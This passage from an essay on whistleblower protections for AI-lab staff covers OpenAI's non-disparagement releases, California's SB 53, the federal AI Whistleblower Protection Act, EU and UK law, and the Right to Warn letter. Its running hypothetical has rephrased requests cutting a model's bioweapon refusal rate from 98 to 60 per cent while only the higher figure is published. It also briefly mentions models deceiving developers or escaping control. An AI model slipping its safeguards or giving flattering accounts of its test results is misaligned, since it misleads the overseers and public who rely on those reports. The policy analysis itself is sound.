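The five were probably a small fraction of the people OpenAI had released. Kelsey Piper wrote in the comments that she had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her OpenAI had released them. Many others told her the same, but the "overwhelming majority" of people who received the company's email did not immediately comment publicly. OpenAI did not always email people who had signed before 2019, but it released them if they asked.

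Some people may have kept quiet because of how OpenAI worded the release. One former employee, who had joined in 2017, received an email that lifted the bans on criticising the company and recruiting its staff, but not the promise to keep the agreement secret. The employee therefore felt unable to say "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement", and asked the personnel department for permission, which it gave. Others received a broader message that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". A promise not to enforce an agreement is weaker than a release from it, and another former employee pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

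The list is also unsuited to a before-and-after test because it records who announced that they were free to criticise OpenAI, not who did so. The release cannot fully explain the open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 others published soon afterwards, in June 2024, because at least five of the signatories had never been under the exit agreement. Kokotajlo had refused to sign it, and four others still worked at OpenAI. Publicity about the exit papers may also have encouraged people to speak, as the Weinstein scandal seems to have encouraged Glassdoor reviewers.

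A better test would count public criticism of OpenAI by its former staff in the year before and the year after it released them from their clauses, and compare the change with the change in criticism of other developers by their former staff. People with mutual clauses, whom OpenAI did not release, could serve as a second comparison group. But there were few of them and they were probably more senior, so they would differ from the rest in other ways.

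### Other reasons for staying quiet

The comments on the list also include accounts from people who had signed. One former employee had sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. They said that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still had some effect, because they wanted to be known for keeping agreements so that AI developers would trust them with confidential information.

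The same person thought three other things did more to discourage criticism: confidentiality agreements, the developers' informal power (a company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues), and a wish to be a neutral expert rather than a campaigner. This is one person's account, and people may underestimate how much money influences them. But it is consistent with Kempner's finding that people censor themselves even without a contract.

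Jacob Hilton, another former employee whom OpenAI had released from a non-disparagement agreement, suggested more ordinary reasons for staying silent. He suggested that some people were still deciding what to say or were unsure of their legal position, that most did not want to join a public controversy, and that many did not want to disparage their old employer. Hilton disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, though he called its use of the agreements "highly inappropriate".

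If the engineer in the running example left OpenAI and the company released her from the clause completely, her behaviour would depend on why she had been silent:

| Main reason for her silence | What she would probably do after the release |
|---|---|
| Fear of the non-disparagement clause | Publicly criticise the 98 per cent figure |
| Confidentiality | Criticise the published method, but not mention the second run |
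| Her career, or friends still at the company | Stay quiet until she changes field or they leave |
| A wish to appear neutral | Raise the problem privately, or write about testing in general |
| No serious complaint | Say nothing, even in an anonymous survey |

Outsiders would see no public criticism of OpenAI in three of the five cases, so the silence of most former staff in 2024 is weak evidence. It doesn't show that the clause was harmless, because the people it had frightened may have been a minority or may also have had other reasons to stay quiet.

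One commenter proposed a standard for concluding that the clause had influenced someone in a position of trust. It required evidence that the person had said something bland about OpenAI while knowing of a problem that the clause, rather than ordinary confidentiality, stopped them from mentioning. Another asked how anyone could obtain such evidence. The standard is reasonable for accusing an individual, but too strict for deciding whether the clauses do harm overall. The Glassdoor study found an effect across millions of reviews without identifying anyone who had held back.

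Anonymous surveys of current and former staff can give a better idea of why people stay silent, if the questions are specific. Asking whether employees fear retaliation or trust the company's reporting channels measures the general mood, but it can't distinguish the effect of a contract from the effect of a manager's temper. It is more informative to ask whether they have ever decided not to raise a particular safety concern, and whether the reason was a non-disparagement clause, confidentiality, worry about their career or doubt about the concern itself. The survey should not ask for a job title, because in a small testing team that could identify the respondent.

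## Which laws and rules protect a dissenter in each setting?

An employee who keeps quiet for fear of retaliation is partly guessing whether the law would protect them. Many countries and American states prohibit retaliation for certain reports, known as protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies usually depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. Academics depend more on their terms of employment, which can protect criticism made to either a regulator or a newspaper.

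### Tenure and academic freedom

Academic freedom means that scholars can research, teach and publish without their institution punishing them for their conclusions. The best-known American version is a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges. The statement is not a law, so it binds a private university mainly if the university has written the principles into its contracts or staff handbook. Public universities must also respect the constitutional right to free speech, though courts have not settled how far that right covers an academic's professional work.

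Tenure protects academic freedom by limiting the grounds for dismissal. After a probation of up to seven years, a university either gives an academic a permanent post or lets her go. It can dismiss a tenured academic only for adequate cause, such as misconduct, or in a financial emergency, and it normally has to prove the cause at a hearing before other academics. Most American employees, including staff at AI developers, work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. An engineer who loses her job for criticising a test therefore has to show that her employer broke a law by dismissing her.

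The difference matters most when the employer uses a pretext. If a university tried to dismiss a tenured professor over something as minor as the $12.50 overcharge in Omar Shafey's case, it would have to persuade a panel of her peers that this justified dismissal.

Tenure protects little besides the job. The zoologist Clyde Manwell kept his chair at Adelaide but lost research funding and honours students. Tenure also doesn't require a university to pay for a professor's lawyer when a company threatens to sue, and it doesn't give the professor any right to a sponsor's data.

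Tenure also doesn't protect most people who teach at American universities, because they neither have it nor hold a post that leads to it. When a fixed-term contract runs out, the university can decline to renew it without proving anything. David Kern, a hospital employee on a five-year contract, lost his post at Brown this way even though the university had declared its support for his academic freedom. Even if a doctor has a university title, the hospital, which has no tradition of tenure, may control her salary and access to patients.

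### Rules against publication vetoes

Universities have also tried to keep restrictions out of research contracts. The University of California already prohibited contracts that gave sponsors a veto when Betty Dong signed one, but no central office checked hers. After the dispute over Nancy Olivieri's work, the University of Toronto banned terms that could stop clinical researchers from disclosing risks. Such a ban gives researchers a reason to refuse the clause and stops a company from taking the study to a more accommodating colleague at the same university, though the company can still take it to another university.

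In September 2001 the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, including the editors of JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that they would not review or publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Many would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement that she had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. Drug companies want their trials in these journals because doctors read them, so the editors had some power over contracts at any university.

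The Danish trial protocols allow a rough comparison of contracts before and after the announcement. Gøtzsche and colleagues found similar constraints on publication in protocols from the mid-1990s and from 2004, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that they were still common in industry-sponsored trials approved in 2012 and 2013. The announcement clearly did not end these constraints, but it may have removed some of the worst terms. The Danish counts might not show such a change, because they include constraints the editors did not object to, such as letting a sponsor comment on a paper or briefly delay it. Nobody knows what the contracts would have looked like without the announcement.

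The editors' rule is hard to enforce because editors usually see the paper but not the contract. They also can't rely on the paper to disclose restrictions, since most of the articles that Kasenda and colleagues checked didn't mention the agreement on publication. Nor does the rule help when a sponsor stops the author from submitting the paper at all. The rule helps a researcher most before she signs, when she can tell the company that a veto would make the study unpublishable. If she has already signed, a strict editor might reject her paper because her contract contains a veto.

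AI developers have less reason to worry about editors, since they can publish safety claims on their own websites.

Fixed-term and hospital staff have some protection under federal law if government money pays for their work. According to Congress Docket, current law forbids reprisals against employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who give Congress or another appropriate official evidence of certain misconduct involving federal funds. The statute also covers subcontractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It protects disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it might cover a warning from an employee of an AI developer that has a federal contract. However, a court might require some connection between the danger and the contract, and the statute does not protect conversations with journalists.

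### American securities and labour law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has a rule (Rule 21F-17) that forbids anyone to impede a person from telling it about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues stress that a company can break the rule even if its contract never stopped anyone from reporting. The SEC therefore doesn't need to find an employee who kept quiet, which is very hard.

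In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had broken this rule. According to The Washington Post, they said the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC pays these awards to people whose information leads to large penalties.

OpenAI's leaked exit agreement supports this complaint only in part. It expressly allowed former staff to give information to government agencies. It made them give up any money from OpenAI that might result from doing so, but the SEC pays its awards itself, so they may have remained eligible for those. The complaint may have concerned other agreements with worse wording. Two years later, Gitau and colleagues recommended the rule as a model for AI law but mentioned no penalty against OpenAI, so the complaint remains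 unproven.

A second federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, may protect staff at listed companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer at Google, whose parent company is listed, could argue that the misleading 98 per cent figure deceived investors. But if the company had told investors honestly about a dangerous model, she would have no fraud to report.

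American labour law instead protects employees' right to act together over their pay and conditions. The National Labor Relations Board relied on it when it ruled against the McLaren Macomb hospital's severance agreement, which banned disparaging remarks. The law excludes supervisors and managers, so a researcher who runs a safety team may have no claim. It also may not cover a warning that a model could help terrorists, because that concerns the public rather than working conditions. Even if the Board ruled against a clause, it might only narrow it to protect talk about pay and leave the rest in place. OpenAI's exit agreement already preserved these labour rights and still banned criticism for life.

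### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, either to a government agency or to someone at the company who can investigate it. The law used to be of limited use to AI safety staff because few laws governed how developers tested their models or what they said about the results.

SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, gave employees more to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the largest developers must now publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Breaking any of these duties is illegal, so every employee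 can report it under the general law.

This helps the engineer in the running example a great deal, because SB 53 lists helping someone make a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk. If she reasonably believes that the 98 per cent figure misleads the public about that risk, she can tell California's attorney general, and the company must not punish her, even if she turns out to be wrong. The Institute notes that employees had never before had this protection for correcting a company's statements about its safety framework, but the correction goes to the authorities, who might not publish it.

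SB 53 protects fewer people when they warn about dangers that break no law. According to the definitions on FindLaw, the employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could mean a few members of the safety team, or anyone who works on information security. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented. Many employees will not know whether they qualify until a court interprets it.

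The danger must also be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. If an engineer calculated that a model's bad medical advice would kill 500 people over a year, her warning would fall outside the definition because the deaths would not happen in one incident and medical advice is not on the list.

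The threshold is also hard to apply to risks that nobody can measure well. An inspector who sees a cracked dam can estimate how many people live below it, but an engineer who finds that a model sometimes deceives its developer may have no defensible estimate of how many people it could harm. The Institute fears that this uncertainty will deter people from speaking up.

SB 53 protects an employee who qualifies if she takes her warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or certain colleagues with power to investigate. This list omits external evaluators. It also omits the public, even when the danger is imminent, although Tech Policy Press describes the law as protecting staff who "warn the public". If OpenAI did dismiss Tomek Korbak over what he told METR, SB 53 would probably not have protected that conversation. It might have protected him if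 he had taken the same concern to the attorney general.

SB 53 restricts the contracts themselves more than most laws do. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer must not make, adopt or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example by displaying a notice at work or sending one each year. That could correct the mistaken belief that a clause binds them completely, although Prescott and Starr found that correct information about noncompete clauses does not undo all of their effect.

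The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice, because only a handful of people could know about the engineer's second run, and the Institute points out that nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops a company from trying to identify her.

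She may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if her employer identifies and punishes her.

If the company fires her after a protected report, she has to show only that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This protects her well against pretexts. If the company suddenly discovers an old breach of policy, for example, it would have to convince the court that it would have fired her for that breach even if she had reported nothing.

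The court can also grant temporary relief before the case ends, taking into account the chilling effect on her colleagues, and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue a company must exceed to count as a large developer. Other breaches of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million. Damages awarded to the employee may deter retaliation more than the fine does.

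Many people who work on AI safety have no protection under SB 53. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As of January 2026, the Institute could publicly identify only OpenAI and xAI as having passed that threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. The law usually doesn't cover contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses, and it doesn't cover the staff of external evaluators. California has since set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks but does not mention any new protection for people who blow the whistle while doing that work.

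### New York's broader definition of danger

New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to a single person can be enough. An engineer in New York could therefore report the dangerous medical advice to a public body even if the expected deaths did not exceed 50 or were spread across separate incidents.

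New York's RAISE Act adds rules specifically for AI developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups it with SB 53 and an Illinois bill, SB 315, in an emerging framework of safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The state's general whistleblower law matters at least as much to employees, because it applies regardless of how much computing power their employer has used. It protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, but an employee who goes to a newspaper about a lawful risk is still unprotected.

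### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate to give AI workers the same protection nationwide. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The Institute for Law & AI considers the second ground the bill's most important feature, because the worker would not need to identify a law that the company had broken.

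The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about Chinese espionage was such a report. If the bill had been law in 2024, and a court had accepted that the board had the power to deal with the problem, OpenAI could not lawfully have punished him for sending the memo.

Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with power to act. Including Congress is useful because "federal authority" in SB 53 may not cover its members. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. She could win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.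 A contract could not take away these rights or force her into arbitration first, as OpenAI's exit agreement would have done.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the phrase about failing to respond "appropriately". Suppose the engineer reports that the model's real refusal rate is 60 per cent, and her managers add a filter that blocks a few obvious requests. Under the bill's wording, she might have to show both that the danger exists and that the filter was an inadequate response. The company could defend itself by citing almost any measure it had taken. Gitau and colleagues would protect her for reporting the danger, whatever the company did about it. Their version seems better, since an employee often cannot see everything her managers have done.

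Another weak point is that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, so a long-serving employee with a large holding cannot know how much she is risking. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is in equity and a court counts only the cash, double back pay for one year comes to about $557,000, the same as she would have earned by keeping quiet. If the court also counts the equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. Someone on a work visa may risk even more, because losing the job can mean having to leave the country, and the bill does not mention immigration status.

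The bill also does less about contracts than its supporters' arguments suggest. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the law. Yet the bill would still let an employer give a departing employee a broad silence clause. The clause would be unenforceable against a protected report, but the employee would have to know that. Gitau and colleagues want to copy Rule 21F-17 and forbid clauses that staff could reasonably read as banning such reports. The studies of noncompete clauses support this proposal, because they show that workers often obey terms that no court would enforce.

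Staff of outside evaluators would also lack protection. A METR employee who found that a developer had hidden a bad test result, for example, would not be the developer's employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose extending protection to anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would be a large change, but evaluators may well be the first people outside a company to see that a published safety claim is wrong.

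Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it. WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no action on the bill since it reached that committee on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but it was still pending in August. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the White House favoured a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

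A federal law could leave some employees with less protection if it also overrode state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one proposal to override state AI laws. Transparency International U.S. (2025) supports Grassley's bill but argues that Congress must never trade whistleblower protections for such a ban on state rules. If Congress cancelled SB 53's rule against misleading safety statements without a similar replacement, the engineer would lose the protection that covers the violation she can report most easily.

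### When European and British law protect going public

Gitau and colleagues write that allowing employees to make disclosures directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. The European Union allows it on certain conditions. Its Whistleblower Directive, which member states must write into national law, has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

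A worker in Paris who believes a developer has broken the AI Act can report it inside the company or to an authority. The EU's AI Office has its own channel for such reports. She can go to the press if she has already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go to the press immediately if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authority is colluding with the company. She cannot waive any of these rights by contract.

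The EU whistleblower directive covers a wide range of people and lets them report to a range of recipients, but the report must concern a breach of EU law. If the AI Act permits a developer to release a dangerous model, the directive does not protect a worker who warns about the release, though her own country's law may.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show any of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include cases where somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if the danger is legal and only one person is at risk. The Act voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The lifetime clause that Sofia Liguori defied at Google DeepMind's London office therefore could not stop staff from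 making protected disclosures, though it might still cover other criticism.

A British worker can normally make such a disclosure to her employer, or to an official body on a government list if the matter falls within its remit. Going to a newspaper is protected only if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and is acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must usually also have raised the matter with her employer or a listed body first, or reasonably believe that her employer would punish her or that evidence would disappear. These conditions are looser if the problem is exceptionally serious.

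These conditions leave much ordinary criticism unprotected. A worker has to disclose information, so an article that merely calls a developer reckless would probably not qualify. The word "likely" may also exclude some warnings from AI safety staff, because many of the risks that worry them are enormous but improbable. A tribunal might decide that a 5 per cent chance of disaster does not make harm likely.

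### One warning from four people

Suppose four people separately discover that a model's refusal rate for biological weapons requests falls from 98 to 60 per cent if someone rephrases the requests. The first is a tenured professor at a public university in California, who tested the version that anyone can use. The second is a researcher at a Californian hospital, who found the problem in a study that the developer funded under a contract that lets it veto publication. The third is an engineer at the developer's San Francisco office, and the fourth is her colleague in London, whose contract bans criticism of the company for life. The developer counts as a large developer under SB 53.

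At first the company publishes only the 98 per cent figure, which may be illegally misleading. Later it publishes both figures and keeps selling the model. The four still think the model is too dangerous, but assume that the sale is now lawful.

| Who gives the warning | Reporting the misleading figure to an authority | Telling a newspaper about the lawful risk | Main remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
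| Tenured professor | Yes | Yes | A hearing before other academics, then a court |
| Hospital researcher | Protected from the hospital, but not from the developer | Her contract forbids publishing the results without consent | A claim against the hospital if it punishes her for the report to the authority |
| Engineer in San Francisco | Protected | Not protected | Damages, legal fees and temporary court orders, but only for reports to the listed recipients |
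| Engineer in London | Protected if the body is on the official list and covers the subject | Protected if she meets the conditions | A claim for compensation in an employment tribunal |

The professor has the most freedom. She can write to the attorney general and speak to a newspaper on the same day, without first classifying the risk as legal or illegal. To dismiss her, the university would have to prove adequate cause. The developer could sue her for defamation only if she said something false, but it could close her account or refuse to work with her again, and tenure offers no remedy for either. She also has the least evidence, because without the company's logs she cannot show that it knew about the 60 per cent figure when it published the other one.

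The hospital researcher can report the misleading figure to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law should protect her from her own employer if she reasonably believes that the developer broke the law. SB 53 does not help her because she doesn't work for the developer. The developer could end the study and cancel its funding. Once both figures are public, she has no violation to report. She could discuss what the developer has published, but the veto would still cover her own results. Her best hope is that the hospital will pay a lawyer to challenge the contract. If a federal grant paid for part of the study, she might have some protection for warning an official.

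The engineer in San Francisco has the best evidence because she has inside knowledge of the second run. She can take it to the attorney general or report it anonymously inside the company. If she lost her job as a result, the company would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. Even after the company has published both figures, she can warn the authorities about the sale if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes that the sale creates a specific and substantial danger of the required size. These protections don't apply if she gives the same warning to a newspaper. Her employer can then dismiss her, and can sue her if she has signed an enforceable non-disparagement clause.

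Her colleague in London may be able to give that newspaper the same document without losing her legal protection. It would help her case to tell her managers first and keep a record of their answer, because a tribunal would consider whether she had given them a chance to act. If the company then dismissed her for the disclosure, she could claim compensation with no fixed upper limit, and could apply within seven days for an order to continue her pay until the hearing. But the company had already published both figures, so readers could see the danger without her, and she would need to persuade the tribunal that going to the press was still reasonable. She would have a stronger case if she had gone to the press while the 60 per cent figure was still secret.

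## When are limits on what AI employees say justified?

None of these laws lets employees publish whatever they like, and even whistleblower advocates generally accept that AI developers need some secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired after he sent a security memo to its board, wanted the company to guard its secrets more closely. People disagree about what a developer may keep secret and who should decide.

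### The case for confidentiality

A developer may spend years on a training method that an engineer could explain to a rival in one conversation. If engineers were free to do this, developers would have less reason to invest in new methods. People who fear a race between AI companies have another reason to want trade secrets protected, because a leak lets competitors catch up and puts more pressure on the leader to hurry.

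Security matters even more. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals, and the developer can't get the copy back. Smaller disclosures can help attackers too. For instance, the exact rephrased requests in the running example would be useful to someone who wanted a biological weapon. Test logs may also contain customers' private conversations.

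Candid internal debate is harder to weigh. Safety staff should be able to write "this test is worthless" in a draft without expecting to read it in a newspaper. If they expect leaks, they may voice their doubts only in conversation, leaving no record for later investigators. ABC News reported that OpenAI made a similar argument after the October 2026 dismissals, saying it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". But employees who fear dismissal for reasons they don't understand will also stop writing things down.

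An employee may also misjudge what is safe to reveal because she sees only part of the company's work. An engineer might think a jailbreak phrase is harmless now that her team has fixed the model, without knowing that it still works on another one. A company that withholds too much can publish later, but it can't take back a leak. This argument for withholding is weaker if people are relying on a misleading safety claim while the company waits.

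### Why non-disparagement clauses need a different argument

These are good reasons for a confidentiality agreement, but they barely support a non-disparagement clause. On its own, such a clause would let the engineer explain the training method to a rival as long as she didn't disparage the company, but it would stop her from criticising a test that anyone can read about.

An insider's opinion does disclose something, as a company could point out. If someone who ran the tests writes that she would not rely on the 98 per cent figure, readers may guess that she has seen something they haven't. But that guess would be of little use to a thief or an attacker, and the clause allows praise, which also hints at what insiders have seen. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, writes that "employee praise rings hollow" if staff can do nothing else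 in public. If six of ten departing testers trust a test and four don't, a clause that everyone obeys leaves the public with up to six endorsements and no objections. Readers who know about the clause can't tell how many of the silent testers disagree.

Non-disparagement clauses have some reasonable uses. People settling a personal dispute may want the insults to stop, and a company may fairly expect a manager not to campaign against a product while she runs it. Colleagues may also speak more freely in meetings if they don't expect one another to attack them by name later. These reasons could justify a mutual promise that has an end date, covers the people involved and makes an exception for safety risks. They don't justify a lifetime ban on true criticism, especially one that a company enforces by threatening equity its staff have already earned.

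### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, was an attempt to draw this line. Eleven of its 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories asked developers to commit to four principles:

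1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff take concerns to the public as well as to those three bodies, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
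4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Saunders explains the third principle by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information is anything non-public, including an embarrassing internal discussion. The engineer could therefore publish the 60 per cent figure, which would not help anyone build the model, but not the training method.

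The requests that got past the safeguards don't fit this division well. They would not help a rival copy the model, so they are hardly trade secrets in Saunders' sense, but they are probably the most dangerous thing she knows. The signatories partly address this by accepting that people who report concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily. An explicit exception for information that helps attackers would be safer.

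The fourth principle goes furthest because Saunders applies it to all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets. He imagines an employee who anonymously reports a problem to a company that promises an answer within 30 days. When she hears nothing, she talks to a reporter but reveals as little as possible. The principle would protect her, but not a colleague who ignored a working process and posted a rant containing intellectual property. Where no adequate process exists, the signatories want staff to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

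Joshua Achiam objected that this would let safety staff disclose whatever they thought necessary, and that leaks from a leading developer could be dangerous. Saunders' conditions answer part of the objection. But a company is more likely to reply "we looked into this and disagree" than to say nothing for 30 days, and the signatories do not specify who would decide whether the process had then failed. Achiam has a point if the employee decides, but the principle would give employees little protection if the company does.

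An independent organisation could decide instead. Saunders suggests one that keeps the details secret but is credible enough to announce that it has received several serious concerns and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly. The public would have to trust the organisation's judgement without seeing the evidence, but that is still better than making employees choose between leaking and staying silent.

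Achiam also feared that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later disclose what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in discussions of product launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but Achiam was mainly worried about staff disclosing information outside the company.

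Others accept the first three principles but doubt that any company would keep a promise not to retaliate against people who leak. A narrower promise might be more realistic. A developer could keep the right to dismiss someone who reveals secrets, but agree not to sue her or interfere with her vested equity if she was raising a serious risk in good faith.

Nanda signed the letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he kept his job. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, he still works there and runs the team studying how models work internally. But he had said that he had nothing to warn about at the time, so his case is weak evidence of how the company would treat someone who did.

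### When scientists restricted bird flu research

Academic science also withholds some findings. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread between people. Both teams had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among humans.

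The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing them in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that possible benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds for dangerous mutations, did not justify the risk that someone would misuse the results. The board wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

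The board changed its mind in March 2012. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that it voted unanimously to recommend full publication of a revised version of one paper, and 12 to 6 in favor of the other. By then, 22 scientists and health officials meeting in Geneva had called for full publication, and the board had received more information about how easily the viruses spread. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, gave the more practical reason that there was no good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one.

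The board's chair said it did not intend to restrict access to the details for people with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Redaction failed partly because nobody had arranged how those people would get the information.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 40 companies access to its Mythos model to find weaknesses in critical software, but a confidentiality agreement stopped them from warning other organisations about what they found. After Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained, Anthropic added exceptions in May 2026 for sharing urgent threats with trusted partners, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). The office had an interest in claiming a success, and the agreement bound companies rather than employees. Still, the change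 shows that a contract can let potential victims be warned while keeping the information from attackers.

The bird flu dispute supports some secrecy at AI developers, but much less than their contracts have imposed. The board first proposed publishing the papers' conclusions without the methods. Under the same rule, the engineer would publish the fall from 98 to 60 per cent but withhold the requests that caused it. The board also had no legal power over the journals, and scientists could publicly disagree with it. Its members split over one of the two papers even after reading them, which is a reason not to leave such decisions to one worried employee or one manager.

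### Censorship with good intentions

The board members were trying to prevent a pandemic, but well-meant decisions can still be wrong. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023), Clark, Jussim and colleagues define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. The board's first recommendation fits that definition, even if it was justified. Clark and colleagues argue that scientists do much of the censoring themselves, often to protect a colleague's career or shield vulnerable groups from harm.

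In one survey the paper cites, 34 per cent of US academics said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25 per cent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The paper also examines 64 cases in which scholars targeted other scholars over their research, nearly all of which involved concerns about harm. Those cases come from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that has employed some of the paper's authors. Many of the controversies in the group's wider collection concerned race, so they offer little guidance on how often people exaggerate the danger of information about weapons.

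The argument about motives also applies to a manager who blocks the engineer's paper for fear of helping terrorists. The manager may be sincere and still overestimate the danger, especially if the paper also embarrasses the company. Clark and colleagues accept that restrictions may be reasonable when harms are extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, and they mention pandemics and nuclear war. For other harms, they want evidence rather than an editor's intuition.

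They also propose testing for bias by sending journals papers with identical methods but different results and seeing which ones the journals reject. AI developers could borrow this method by letting an outside group send their reviewers two versions of the engineer's paper, one reporting that rephrasing made no difference and the other that refusals fell to 60 per cent. If the reviewers found more "dangerous" details in the second version, they would be protecting the company's reputation, whether or not they realised it. The reviewers would have to agree to such tests in advance, and would not be told which papers were genuine.

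### Telling an external evaluator too much

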